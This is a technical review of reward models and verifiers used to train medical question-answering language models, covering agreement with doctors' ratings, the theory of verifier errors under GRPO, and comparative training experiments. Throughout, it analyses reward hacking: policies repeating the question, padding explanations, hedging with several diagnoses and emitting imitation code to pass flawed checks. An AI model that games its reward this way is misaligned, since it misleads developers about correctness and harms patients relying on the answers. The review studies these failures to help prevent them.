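These results probably overstate how well the models' scores agree with human judgment. The team dropped pairs when the experts could not agree on a label or both answers were wrong, but a reward model has to score such answers in training too. The test also covers models from 2024, so it doesn't show how well a reward model built on a newer one could do.

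### Longer answers and doctors' ratings

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scorers with expert ratings of answers to patients' questions, which often need several sentences of advice. It has 16,041 ratings in English and Chinese. Two practising dermatologists rated the English answers about skin conditions, and two doctors from general surgery and emergency medicine rated those about wounds. Each answer received a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the doctors could disagree with the reference answers. For general health questions, *MORQA* used existing ratings from a 2017 competition.

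The table shows how closely each scorer followed the doctors' overall ratings in English. A correlation of 1 means a scorer's scores rise and fall exactly with the doctors' ratings, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Each figure is the average of three standard correlation measures.

| Scorer | How it works | Skin conditions | General health | Wounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Counts words shared in the same order | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
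| BERTScore | Compares words by meaning | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| BLEURT | Small model trained on human ratings of text | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Language model trained to grade | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Even the best correlations with human judgment are modest. The prompted judges were the most consistent, but BERTScore matched them on general health questions and beat GPT-4o on a set of Chinese consultations, with a correlation of 0.36 versus 0.29. Yim and colleagues suggest that scorers that need less computation do well in Chinese because the Chinese answers are shorter.

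Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model that receives the question, the answer and the references, is the closest of these to a reference-based reward model. Its training was general rather than medical, and it trailed both prompted judges on all three sets. The doctors also rated separate qualities of the skin and wound answers, including completeness and factual accuracy. Prometheus's scores had correlations with completeness of 0.24 for skin and 0.21 for wounds, but only 0.10 and 0.13 with accuracy. GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.32 and 0.35) than with completeness (0.23 and 0.29). A policy trained on Prometheus's scores would probably learn to write complete answers sooner than correct ones. *MORQA* tested neither RM-7B nor the HuatuoGPT-o1 verifiers, so their good results on short answers may not carry over to advice of this length.

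GRPO depends on how answers to the same question compare. Yim and colleagues also tested whether the scorer gave the same win, loss or tie as the doctors when comparing two systems' answers to a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 62% to 64% of English cases and Prometheus in 55% to 61%. A single policy's answers to one question are usually more alike than answers from different systems, so ranking them is probably harder.

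The results support giving the scorer a reference. Without one, GPT-4o's correlation with the doctors was 0.18 on skin conditions and 0.24 on wounds. With one reference, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.32. With three, both were 0.38, an increase for wounds but a decrease for skin conditions, perhaps because the dermatology references varied so much.

A reference answer is only one doctor's way of answering. Yim and colleagues took wound-care answers written by doctors and scored each against other doctors' answers to the same question. GPT-4o, as judge, gave the doctors' English answers an average of 0.55 and its own answers 0.61. The doctors, however, accepted 97.5% of one another's answers and gave GPT-4o's an average of 0.86. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o's answers had three references to match and the doctors' had two. GPT-4o may also favour its own writing, but that can't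 fully explain the result, since ROUGE-L and BERTScore also scored its answers slightly higher.

*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two grading errors by a prompted judge that compared final answers with references. The judge gave 0 to an answer about leiomyoma, a benign tumour of smooth muscle, that was essentially correct but left out secondary details such as where the tumour usually occurs. It also gave 1 to an answer that, in the researchers' view, covered only one of the four items in the reference. The reference listed anaemia, blood loss, chronic diseases and haemolysis (the destruction of red blood cells), while the answer listed iron deficiency anaemia, vitamin B12 or folate deficiency, and bone marrow disorders.

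The two examples show a weakness of yes-or-no verdicts on answers with several parts. The judge has to decide how much of the reference an answer must cover, and it was too strict in one example and too lenient in the other. Two examples are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

### Why a fixed test cannot predict training

A test set contains answers that a model wrote before the test. During training, the policy moves towards whatever the scorer rewards, even by mistake, so it can end up writing kinds of answers that were rare in the test set.

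Suppose a verifier judges 96% of ordinary answers correctly but accepts every answer that lists several loosely related conditions. If all such lists are wrong and they make up 1% of the test answers, the measured accuracy is 0.99 × 0.96, or 95%. A sample of 200 test answers would contain about two lists, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. If the policy then learns to answer half of all questions with a list, the same verifier's accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.96, or 48%.

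GRPO can make the policy learn this quickly, because a list that is the only accepted answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87. False negatives tend to become rarer, because the policy learns to use a correct wording less if the verifier rejects it. A 5% error rate on a test can therefore grow or shrink during training, depending on which kinds of errors it includes.

The stage 2 check by Chen and colleagues comes closest to avoiding this problem, because its answers came from a reinforcement learning run. They do not say at which point in the run the answers were sampled, and one could learn little about later answers from an early sample. Zhao and colleagues used answers from a model that had not been trained against RM-7B, and the answers in UltraMedical and *MORQA* came from various existing systems.

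Fixed tests are still useful for ruling out poor scorers, such as a string search that is wrong about a quarter of the time. To check whether a good scorer stays accurate, people have to label new answers as the policy changes, particularly those with high rewards. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained a policy on rewards from their prompted judge. The policy finished with a high average reward but scored lower on science questions than it had at the start.

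## What theory says about errors in the reward

Reward-model overoptimization occurs when training raises a policy's reward but makes its answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one learned reward model as a stand-in for the truth, trained policies against another, and found that the gap between the two scores grew as optimization continued.

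Their reward models returned continuous scores, but reference-based reward models mostly return yes or no, so later researchers have studied what happens when some of those verdicts are wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of this question and concluded that the number of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### Errors that ignore the wording

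Suppose a verifier passes a wrong answer with probability a and fails a correct one with probability b, whatever the wording. A policy that is correct with probability p then earns, on average,

average reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The constant a is the same for every policy, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. This leaves correctness multiplied by 1 − a − b, and that factor is called Youden's index. If a + b is below 1, a more correct policy gets a higher average reward. If it is exactly 1, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so the policy has nothing to learn from. Above 1, training makes the policy less correct.

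GPT-4o's verdicts for HuatuoGPT-o1 were 94.5% accurate during reinforcement learning. If it accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rate, 5.5%, a policy that is right with probability p would earn an average reward of 0.055 + 0.89p. A policy that is right 60% of the time would earn 0.589, and one that is always right would earn 0.945. A 10-point gain in accuracy would add 0.089 to the reward, 11% less than with error-free verdicts, but more accurate policies would still earn more.

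This holds even on questions where most of the accepted answers are wrong. If the policy is right 5% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 50 correct ones, of which about 47 pass, and 950 wrong ones, of which about 52 pass. Over many steps, training still favours the correct answers, because nearly all of them pass, while the wrong ones that pass are drawn at random from 950 answers of every kind.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the effect of random errors depends on how often the policy is right. In a large group, these errors shrink the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers by 11% when the policy is right half the time, but by about 35% when it is right 95% of the time. They therefore weaken the signal most near the end of training, when few real mistakes remain to correct.

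*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this theory for training with noisy verifiers and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning down. Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi cite one that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves an index of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% without errors. At 50% it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. However, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts slow progress.

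The formula also omits a small difference between the effects of false negatives and false positives. A model trained to write code scored 20.8 when the reward had no errors. With the index held at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the answer contains. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

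Suppose the verifier above also passes 98% of answers that merely repeat the question. A policy that always repeats the question would then earn an average reward of 0.98, more than the 0.945 earned by a policy that is always correct, even though it never answers anything. A later section describes a medical policy that did learn to repeat the question during training.

Youden's index is no better than a fixed accuracy test at detecting this problem in advance. If 60% of the policy's answers are correct, 1% repeat the question and 39% are wrong in other ways, the verifier's index is 0.87. If the policy then only repeats the question, the same verifier's index drops to −0.035.

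The comparison between 0.98 and 0.945 assumes that the policy can't avoid the false negatives. A policy that is always correct can get a reward close to 1 if it learns which wordings the verifier accepts. It then gets a slightly higher reward than it would for repeating the question, but the difference is so small that training may not stop a policy from repeating the question.

Egashira and colleagues built such errors into a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one run, the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common format. The policy stopped using that format, and the errors only delayed training.

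False positives did lasting harm, and how much depended on the way of working that came with the wrongly accepted answers. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy opened with that word but still did most of its arithmetic properly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3% in the figures that Gupta and Joshi quote. When the accepted word was "python", which is just as irrelevant to arithmetic, the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier.

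Another verifier accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. By about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer, so rewards within a group no longer differed, and the model stopped improving at a lower level than it reached with clean training. A medical verifier that accepts diagnoses that are slightly too broad could plausibly have the same effect. The policy might settle on "heart disease" and never learn to name the specific condition.

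A high reward for a bad answer is harmless if the policy never writes that answer. In the arithmetic runs, the damage depended on both how often the trigger appeared at the start of training and how much reward it earned, and the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in software tests that accept some faulty programs. The errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems was almost unchanged. The tests still separated correct programs from faulty ones on average, and false positives did not come to dominate training.

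### Why group normalization does not help

Subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the order of the rewards. A wrong answer that passes therefore gets exactly the same advantage as a correct answer that passes in the same group. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, give its size. If k of K answers pass,

advantage of each accepted answer = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

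For a group of 16, the values are as follows. (The first is slightly below the 3.87 given earlier because Li and colleagues use the sample standard deviation.)

| Answers accepted out of 16 | Advantage of each accepted answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 |
| 2 | +2.56 |
| 4 | +1.68 |
| 8 | +0.97 |
| 15 | +0.25 |
| 16 | 0 |

Training reinforces an accepted wrong answer most strongly when few other answers pass, which happens on the questions that are hardest for the policy. If the policy never answers a question correctly and the false-positive rate is 5.5%, at least one of the 16 answers still passes about 60% of the time. Random errors reinforce a different kind of answer each time, so their effects cancel out. But if the verifier tends to accept one kind of wrong answer, training reinforces that kind repeatedly, and there are no correct answers to reinforce instead.

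### What a KL penalty does

By a standard result, the policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(expected reward / β)

where β is the penalty coefficient. The table applies this to the example above, in which the starting policy is correct 60% of the time and repeats the question 1% of the time. It assumes that every answer of a kind has the same chance of passing, and that rewards stay on a scale from 0 to 1.

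| β | Correct | Repeats the question | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| 1 | 78% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A penalty of the right size works well here. At 0.1, the policy stops making its ordinary mistakes and rarely exploits the loophole. At 0.01, its average reward is 0.957, more than a perfectly correct policy could receive, yet it is correct only slightly more often than at the start. Choosing the right size requires some knowledge of the errors in the reward, which developers lack. Su and colleagues set β to 0.01 but normalise the rewards first, so their setting doesn't correspond to a row of the table.

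*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves in general that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but does not determine whether the change favors correct or wrong answers. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. If the starting policy already writes many wrong answers that pass the check, staying close to it preserves them.

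### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues also work out when a rising reward hides a fall in correctness. They assume a fixed verifier that passes every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let A be the share of answers that pass and q the share of those that are wrong. Then

correctness = A × (1 − q)

Training pushes A up, but q can rise too. Correctness falls whenever

A × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in A)

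When the acceptance rate (A) is 0.7 and the share of accepted answers that are wrong (q) is 0.5, raising A by one percentage point raises correctness by 0.5 points, while raising q by one point lowers it by 0.7. Accepted wrong answers can also reinforce themselves during training, because they contribute to each update in proportion to their share. In the simplest case, with one correct answer, one wrong answer that passes and one that fails, the more common of the two accepted answers gains on the other.

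In simulations where 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell. When 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

The team then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing six digits according to a table to give a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right but whose other digits contained an error, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, the share of test answers the verifier accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats showed the same pattern.

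This is clear evidence that GRPO can amplify an error, but the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples of copied hints, so accepted wrong answers already outnumbered correct ones, 39.1% to 30.5%. The experiment doesn't show how often a policy learns such a shortcut without that fine-tuning.

They also show that developers monitoring a training run cannot tell from its logs alone whether the answers the verifier accepts are correct. Two runs with the same verifier and the same random choices could receive identical rewards even if every accepted answer is correct in one and half are wrong in the other. The updates, later answers and logs would then be identical too. To distinguish the two cases, developers need outside information about correctness, such as medical knowledge or a check by a doctor.

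### Training with an exact scorer alongside

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which software can compute the true score of every answer. The task concerns access control, the rules by which a computer system allows or blocks a request. A model with 4 billion parameters explained each decision by naming the features of the request that had caused it. The true score rewarded naming relevant features and penalised naming irrelevant ones. The researchers trained the model on flawed versions of this score while also computing the true score, which started at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

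| Scorer used as the reward | Reward at the end of training | True score on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scorer | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Rules with one missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
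| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |

Without a penalty for irrelevant features, the model padded its explanations with them. In one late example, it named eight features when only three decided the case. On new cases, the flawed scorer gave the first of these runs a score of 0.940, while the run's true score had fallen to 0.667. The explanations did not contain more words, so a length check would have missed the padding.

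Arunkumar and colleagues say random noise merely dilutes the signal, which seems too mild. Errors in 15% of features lowered the true score about as much as the padding did. However, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misread feature at that rate, so the noise was much heavier than the 15% rate implies. In practice, the noisy reward looked poor, whereas the padded explanations earned an almost perfect reward.

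The scorer with a missing rule did no harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, although its scores were far too low. The researchers could measure ranking accuracy before training by counting how often a scorer gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. This happened 21% of the time with the scorer that ignored irrelevant features and 9% of the time with the language-model judge. In ten further runs of the padding experiment, with different software and a range of models and settings, the flawed reward always lowered the true score compared with exact training. But the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

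### Checking a sample of accepted answers

If the problem is a lack of information about correctness, a modest amount may be enough. Moya and colleagues repeated their digit experiment with correct labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the known errors less likely. With about 72 labels per run, correctness rose to 95.2% instead of falling to 2.2%.

Li and colleagues looked for where such labels would help most. An accepted error is reinforced most when few answers in its group pass, so they checked those groups first and gave each error they caught a lower reward than an ordinary failure. On programming problems where about a quarter of the answers cheated the tests, this method nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten steps. Checking groups in random order used about twice as many labels and left the cheating rate at 36% to 52%.

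### Which assumptions hold for medical answers

For short answers, a + b is almost certainly below 1 on average. The hand check of HuatuoGPT-o1's rewards found about 11 errors in 200, too few for a + b to reach 1 unless nearly all the answers were correct or nearly all were wrong. Scores for longer advice follow doctors' ratings only loosely, so a + b is probably much closer to 1 there.

The assumption that reward errors don't depend on an answer's wording is false. Medical scorers have rejected correct answers because of a misspelt reference and accepted diagnoses because they were vague, and RM-7B has accepted answers with no content. The reassuring results on random noise therefore apply to only part of the problem.

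Moya and colleagues assume a fixed verifier, which fits RM-7B and the released 3B verifier because neither changes while the policy trains. They also assume that every correct answer passes, which is not true of any medical scorer described so far. When a verifier rejects some correct answers, their condition for a growing share of errors still applies to the accepted answers, but total correctness also depends on the correct answers that were rejected. The theory also treats every answer as either right or wrong, while the doctors in *MORQA* needed a middle score for partly right answers.

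These controlled experiments used arithmetic, digit replacement, access rules and computer programs, where software can determine whether an answer is correct. None used medical answers, and experiments of this kind have not tested how often a medical policy initially writes answers that its verifier wrongly accepts, or how quickly training makes those answers more common.

Doctors could check a sample, and the workload looks manageable. A run like Chen and colleagues' scores 20,000 answers. If 70% pass and doctors check a quarter of those at one minute each, the work takes about 58 hours. But Moya and colleagues warn that inaccurate labels weaken the correction, and their own digit labels were always right. Doctors sometimes disagree about whether a medical answer is correct, and no one has tested how much disagreement the method can tolerate.

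## Training experiments that compare reward models with simpler rewards

Researchers can find out what a reward model contributes by training the same policy several times, changing only the reward, and comparing the results. Su and colleagues did this with exam questions from many subjects, and training with RM-7B produced much better policies than training with word matching. Qiu and colleagues used RM-7B on medical questions and found it no better than Jaccard similarity, which takes almost no compute.

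### RM-7B against word matching

Su and colleagues started every run from Qwen2.5-7B, trained it on 30,000 exam questions and tested it on 6,000 others. Two of their rewards only match words. One is a containment rule, which returns 1 if the answer contains the reference and 0 otherwise, and the other is Jaccard similarity. The remaining rewards come from RM-7B or its teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as either a yes-or-no verdict or a soft score.

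Further experiments repeated the comparison with three relatives of GRPO. REINFORCE is the oldest and simplest. REINFORCE++ adds PPO's limit on the size of each update, and RLOO compares each answer with the average of the other answers to the same question. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each trained policy answered correctly. The untrained policy scored 15.0%.

| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
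|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rule | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Jaccard similarity | 20.3 | 21.4 | 16.6 |
| 72B teacher, yes or no | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| 72B teacher, soft | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| RM-7B, yes or no | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| RM-7B, soft | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

Every run that used a model as the scorer beat every run that used word matching, though the smallest gap was only 0.3 points. Fine-tuning on the reference answers without reinforcement learning reached 23.1%, which is about a point below the containment rule under REINFORCE and above Jaccard under all three algorithms.

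Jaccard probably did badly because it penalises extra words and the policy reasons before it answers. A correct response that contains all five words of the reference among 100 distinct words scores 0.05, while a wrong five-word answer that shares two words with the reference scores 0.25. Training on such scores teaches the policy to write short answers before it learns to write correct ones.

Under REINFORCE, RM-7B led its teacher by 31.2% to 30.3%, which Su and colleagues call a significant improvement given the difference in size. But with 6,000 test questions, a gap of less than about 1.6 points could easily be chance, and RM-7B led in only three of the table's six comparisons with the teacher. It is fairer to say that the small model did as well as the large one, which is still useful because the small model costs less to run.

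The benefit of soft scores also depends on the algorithm. With RM-7B, soft scores added 3.9 points under REINFORCE and nothing under REINFORCE++. They made almost no difference on school mathematics, which Su and colleagues attribute to the scorer's near-certain verdicts there.

No score for medicine alone is available. Su and colleagues group basic medicine, clinical medicine, public health, pharmacy and Chinese medicine with agronomy, veterinary science and some branches of engineering under applied sciences. Basic medicine is one of the most common subjects in the test, so medical questions probably make up much of this group. Under REINFORCE, scores for applied sciences rose from 13.3% to 28.6% with soft RM-7B, 24.9% with the soft teacher, 21.1% with the containment rule and 16.9% with Jaccard. RM-7B's 7.5-point lead over the containment rule is about as large as its overall lead.

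### Training on more questions

The gap widened when Su and colleagues increased the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. They used RLOO and yes-or-no rewards for these runs.

| Training questions | Containment rule, all subjects | RM-7B, all subjects | Containment rule, applied sciences | RM-7B, applied sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2 | 30.8 | 23.5 | 28.0 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 32.4 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
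| 60,000 | 20.1 | 33.3 | 16.6 | 31.5 |
| 80,000 | 18.0 | 34.6 | 15.1 | 31.6 |
| 100,000 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 13.4 | 32.7 |

With the containment rule, more training eventually made the policy worse. By 100,000 questions, it had lost its entire gain in applied sciences. The rule worked for longer in mathematics, where accuracy rose to 63.1% at 60,000 questions before falling to 51.7%.

Su and colleagues do not explain this decline, but a policy can exploit the containment rule by naming several possibilities, because an answer passes if any one of them is the reference. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained a medical policy from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a similar rule, and it began to put several answers in the space meant for one. A language model instructed to penalise this behaviour marked 43.2% of the policy's answers correct before training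 and 25.2% afterwards. When they trained the same starting model on multiple-choice questions instead, it reached 46.3% on the same open questions.

Su and colleagues also instructed their grader to reject unclear or ambiguous answers. If their policy learned the same trick, its reward would have risen while its test score fell. That is consistent with the table, but only the answers from those runs could confirm that the policy learned it.

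These runs also give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. RM-7B's yes-or-no reward under RLOO gave 30.8% with 20,000 questions in this experiment, but 28.1% with 30,000 in the previous one. The extra questions should not have lowered the score by 2.7 points, so small differences between single runs deserve little weight. The 18-point gap at 100,000 questions is far too large to dismiss as chance.

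### How much of the gap comes from the grader

The 72B model, RM-7B's teacher, graded all of these tests. This favors policies trained on RM-7B's scores over those trained on word matching, because RM-7B scores answers in much the same way as its teacher. When the 72B model also supplied the training reward, the tests effectively measured that same reward on new questions.

Training with RM-7B teaches the policy to put its conclusion on the last line, the only line the grader receives. Training with a containment rule does not, so some correct answers from the rule-trained policy may have failed the test because their conclusions appeared earlier.

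The mathematics runs suggest that layout explains only a small part of the gap. Su and colleagues also trained a policy with an untuned 7B model as the scorer, and it reached 58.8%, compared with 57.2% for the containment rule under REINFORCE and 62.5% for RM-7B. If the untuned scorer also received only the last line, as their method specifies, it rewarded the same layout as RM-7B but gained only 1.6 points over the rule. The other 3.7 points came from fine-tuning the scorer on the teacher's verdicts. RM-7B may grade more accurately, or it may only agree more closely with the model that marks the test. Having doctors mark a few hundred answers from each policy would separate the two explanations for medicine, but Su and colleagues did not do this.

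### Mixing multiple-choice and open questions

Qiu and colleagues tested their policies mainly on multiple-choice questions, so that a program rather than a model could check the answers. They also included multiple-choice questions in training, expecting the clear rewards on these to keep training stable while the policy learned from noisier rewards on open-ended questions.

They took multiple-choice questions from English and Chinese medical exams, and open questions from the HuatuoGPT-o1 collection. An untrained model answered each question 16 times, and they removed the questions it always got right. They then sampled 9,000 English and 9,600 Chinese multiple-choice questions and 16,000 open ones from the harder questions that remained.

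The training algorithm was *DAPO*, which changes GRPO in several ways besides discarding groups with identical rewards. GRPO usually lets an update multiply a token's probability by at most 1.2, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *DAPO* raises this limit to 1.28 but keeps the limit on decreases, which lets unusual answers become more likely faster. It also gives every token in a batch the same weight, whereas under GRPO each token in a long answer counts for less because every answer has the same total weight.

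A further change penalises answers that approach the maximum length. With the settings that Qiu and colleagues list, the limit is 1,024 tokens and the penalty applies to the last 64:

penalty = 0 for answers of up to 960 tokens
penalty = (length − 960) / 64 for longer answers, up to 1

An answer of 992 tokens loses 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. The penalty discourages rambling but doesn't affect the choice between a five-word answer and a 300-word one.

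In the original mathematics experiments, a 32-billion-parameter policy scored 30% on a competition test when trained with ordinary GRPO and 50% with the full set of changes. The last change, discarding uninformative groups, accounted for eight of the 20 percentage points gained.

The table shows average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests after Qiu and colleagues trained three policies. Jaccard similarity scored the open questions.

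| Training data | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.65% | 65.20% | 70.75% |
| 18,600 multiple-choice | 57.19% | 69.79% | 71.59% |
| 16,000 open | 40.24% | 68.27% | 68.79% |
| Both, 34,600 | 59.76% | 72.38% | 71.80% |

The mixture gave the best average for all three policies, but for Qwen3-4B it beat multiple-choice questions alone by only 0.2 points. The mixture is also about twice as large as either part, so the table doesn't show whether its advantage comes from the additional questions or from a stabilising effect.

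In a further experiment, Qiu and colleagues kept the number of questions fixed by taking the same 18,600 multiple-choice questions and rewriting some or all of them as open questions, again with Jaccard rewards. The 7B policy averaged 69.79% when all the questions were multiple-choice, 66.54% when the English half was open, and 63.11% when all of them were open, which is lower than the untrained policy's 65.20%.

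An open question with a Jaccard reward is therefore less useful for training than the same question with options, at least for passing multiple-choice tests. Adding open questions to the existing data still helped, so it makes sense to add them while keeping all the multiple-choice questions. The answer format may also explain part of the gap, because the test program checks for an option letter and a policy trained only on open questions hasn't practiced giving one.

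### Which questions need more sampling

*DAPO* has to replace the groups it discards, so the reward affects computing time as well as the policy. Qiu and colleagues contradict themselves about which type of question needs more rounds of generation to fill a batch. In the main text, they report that training sets made up only of open questions needed more rounds in preliminary experiments. In the appendix, they report that open questions needed fewer rounds than multiple-choice questions.

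The appendix is more convincing, because it plots the number of rounds over training and its explanation follows from how the filter works. With a yes-or-no reward, a policy that is right 95% of the time gets all 16 answers right on 44% of questions, and the filter discards those groups. Sixteen differently worded answers rarely all get the same Jaccard score, so the filter keeps most groups. The main text could also be correct if the preliminary runs used a yes-or-no scorer for the open questions, but Qiu and colleagues don't say which scorer those runs used.

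A strict pass-or-fail reward causes the same problem when questions are too hard. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applied eight reward formulas to the same 6,000 training answers, in groups of six. The pass-or-fail reward gave 99.65% of the answers zero. Only 21 answers scored above zero, so the policy could have learned from at most 21 of the 1,000 groups. A reward that rose steadily with the underlying score gave 62.2% of the answers more than zero.

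However, more varied rewards are not necessarily better. When Jaccard similarity is the reward, the filter keeps a group in the batch even if its scores differ only because some answers have extra words, just as it would if the answers differed in correctness.

### Jaccard against RM-7B in the mixture

Qiu and colleagues then trained the 7B policy on the mixture using other rewards for the open questions. RM-7B returned a yes-or-no verdict, and thresholded Jaccard used the cut-off of 0.6. They drew the 100 dialogues in HealthBench-Small from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, and used Qwen3-32B as the grader.

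| Reward for open questions | Multiple-choice average | HealthBench-Small |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.20% | 0.729 |
| Jaccard | 72.38% | 0.693 |
| Thresholded Jaccard | 71.33% | 0.745 |
| RM-7B | 71.19% | 0.723 |

The multiple-choice results are too close to rank the rewards. Jaccard leads RM-7B by 1.2 points, but chance could produce a gap of roughly 1.9 points, assuming the two sets of test results are independent. Almost half of the lead comes from the biology test, where the model trained with Jaccard answered 16 more of the 717 questions correctly. Qiu and colleagues describe the two rewards as comparable and prefer Jaccard because it needs no trained scorer and less computation.

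HealthBench-Small is even less precise. If the scores of individual dialogues have a standard deviation of 0.25, an average over 100 of them has a margin of error of about 0.05, as large as the difference between the best and worst rewards in the table. Still, all three policies scored lower after training on the mixture with plain Jaccard, by 0.035 for the 7B and 4B policies and by 0.09 for the 3B one. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to the short factual answers in the training data and a reward that favours brevity, since the test dialogues need fuller replies.

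### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Su and colleagues tested open-ended answers, while Qiu and colleagues mainly used multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice test measures whether the policy recognises the right answer, so it can miss an improvement in how well the policy states that answer without options to choose from. RM-7B also gains no advantage from agreeing with the grader on such a test, because a program compares the letters. Qiu and colleagues also ran a separate open-ended test. The RM-7B policy scored highest on it, but its answers were much longer than the others, so that result needs to be considered separately.

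The experiments also differed in how much of the training used the reward under test. In Su and colleagues' runs, it scored every answer. In the mixture, 54% of the questions were multiple-choice, and answers to them always received an exact reward, so the choice of scorer could affect only the other 46%.

Answer length matters too, since Jaccard suits short medical answers better than the longer solutions in Su and colleagues' experiments.

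The two studies are most comparable where they trained on open questions alone with Jaccard rewards. This raised the score of Qiu and colleagues' 7B policy by 3.1 points and that of Su and colleagues' 7B policy by 1.6 to 6.4 points, depending on the algorithm, but lowered the score of Qiu and colleagues' 3B policy by 4.4 points. Su and colleagues found larger gains with RM-7B than with Jaccard. Qiu and colleagues have no result that contradicts this, because they never trained on open questions alone with RM-7B.

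Experiments outside medical question answering also support the idea that a better scorer helps most when answers are hard to match. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier was highly important on mathematics data whose answers are difficult to check. It mattered less for competition problems, many of which have a single number as the answer.

The training algorithm can also change which reward works better. *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026) trained policies to analyse CT scans, with either ROUGE or a language model supplying the reward. The language model reward produced a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, under three of four algorithms. With RLOO, F1 was 35.2 for the language model reward and 29.0 for ROUGE, but with REINFORCE++ it was 31.2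 for the language model reward and 32.6 for ROUGE.

A prompted judge can also do worse than word matching. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) trained policies to write explanations using different rewards. The policy trained with ROUGE, a word-matching reward, had an Elo rating of 1507, and the one trained with a judge had 1481. With that gap, the ROUGE policy should win about 54% of direct comparisons. The best policy, at 1554, learned from a small model that compares the meanings of two texts. Su and colleagues had suggested replacing Jaccard with this kind of reward but did not test it.

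### Choosing between word-based rewards

Developers who decide against a reward model must still choose how to match words, and the choice changes what the policy learns. In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B policy with GRPO on open medical questions and compared three such rewards: ROUGE-L, an exact-match score that gives partial credit for matching words, and the average of the two. An answer earned +1 for correctness if its score passed a threshold and −1 otherwise. The test scores below use the same measures, on a scale from 0 to 100.

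| Reward | ROUGE-L in the test | Exact-match score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.2 | 52.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.3 | 61.5 |
| Exact-match score | 24.1 | 61.8 |
| Average of the two | 39.7 | 69.8 |

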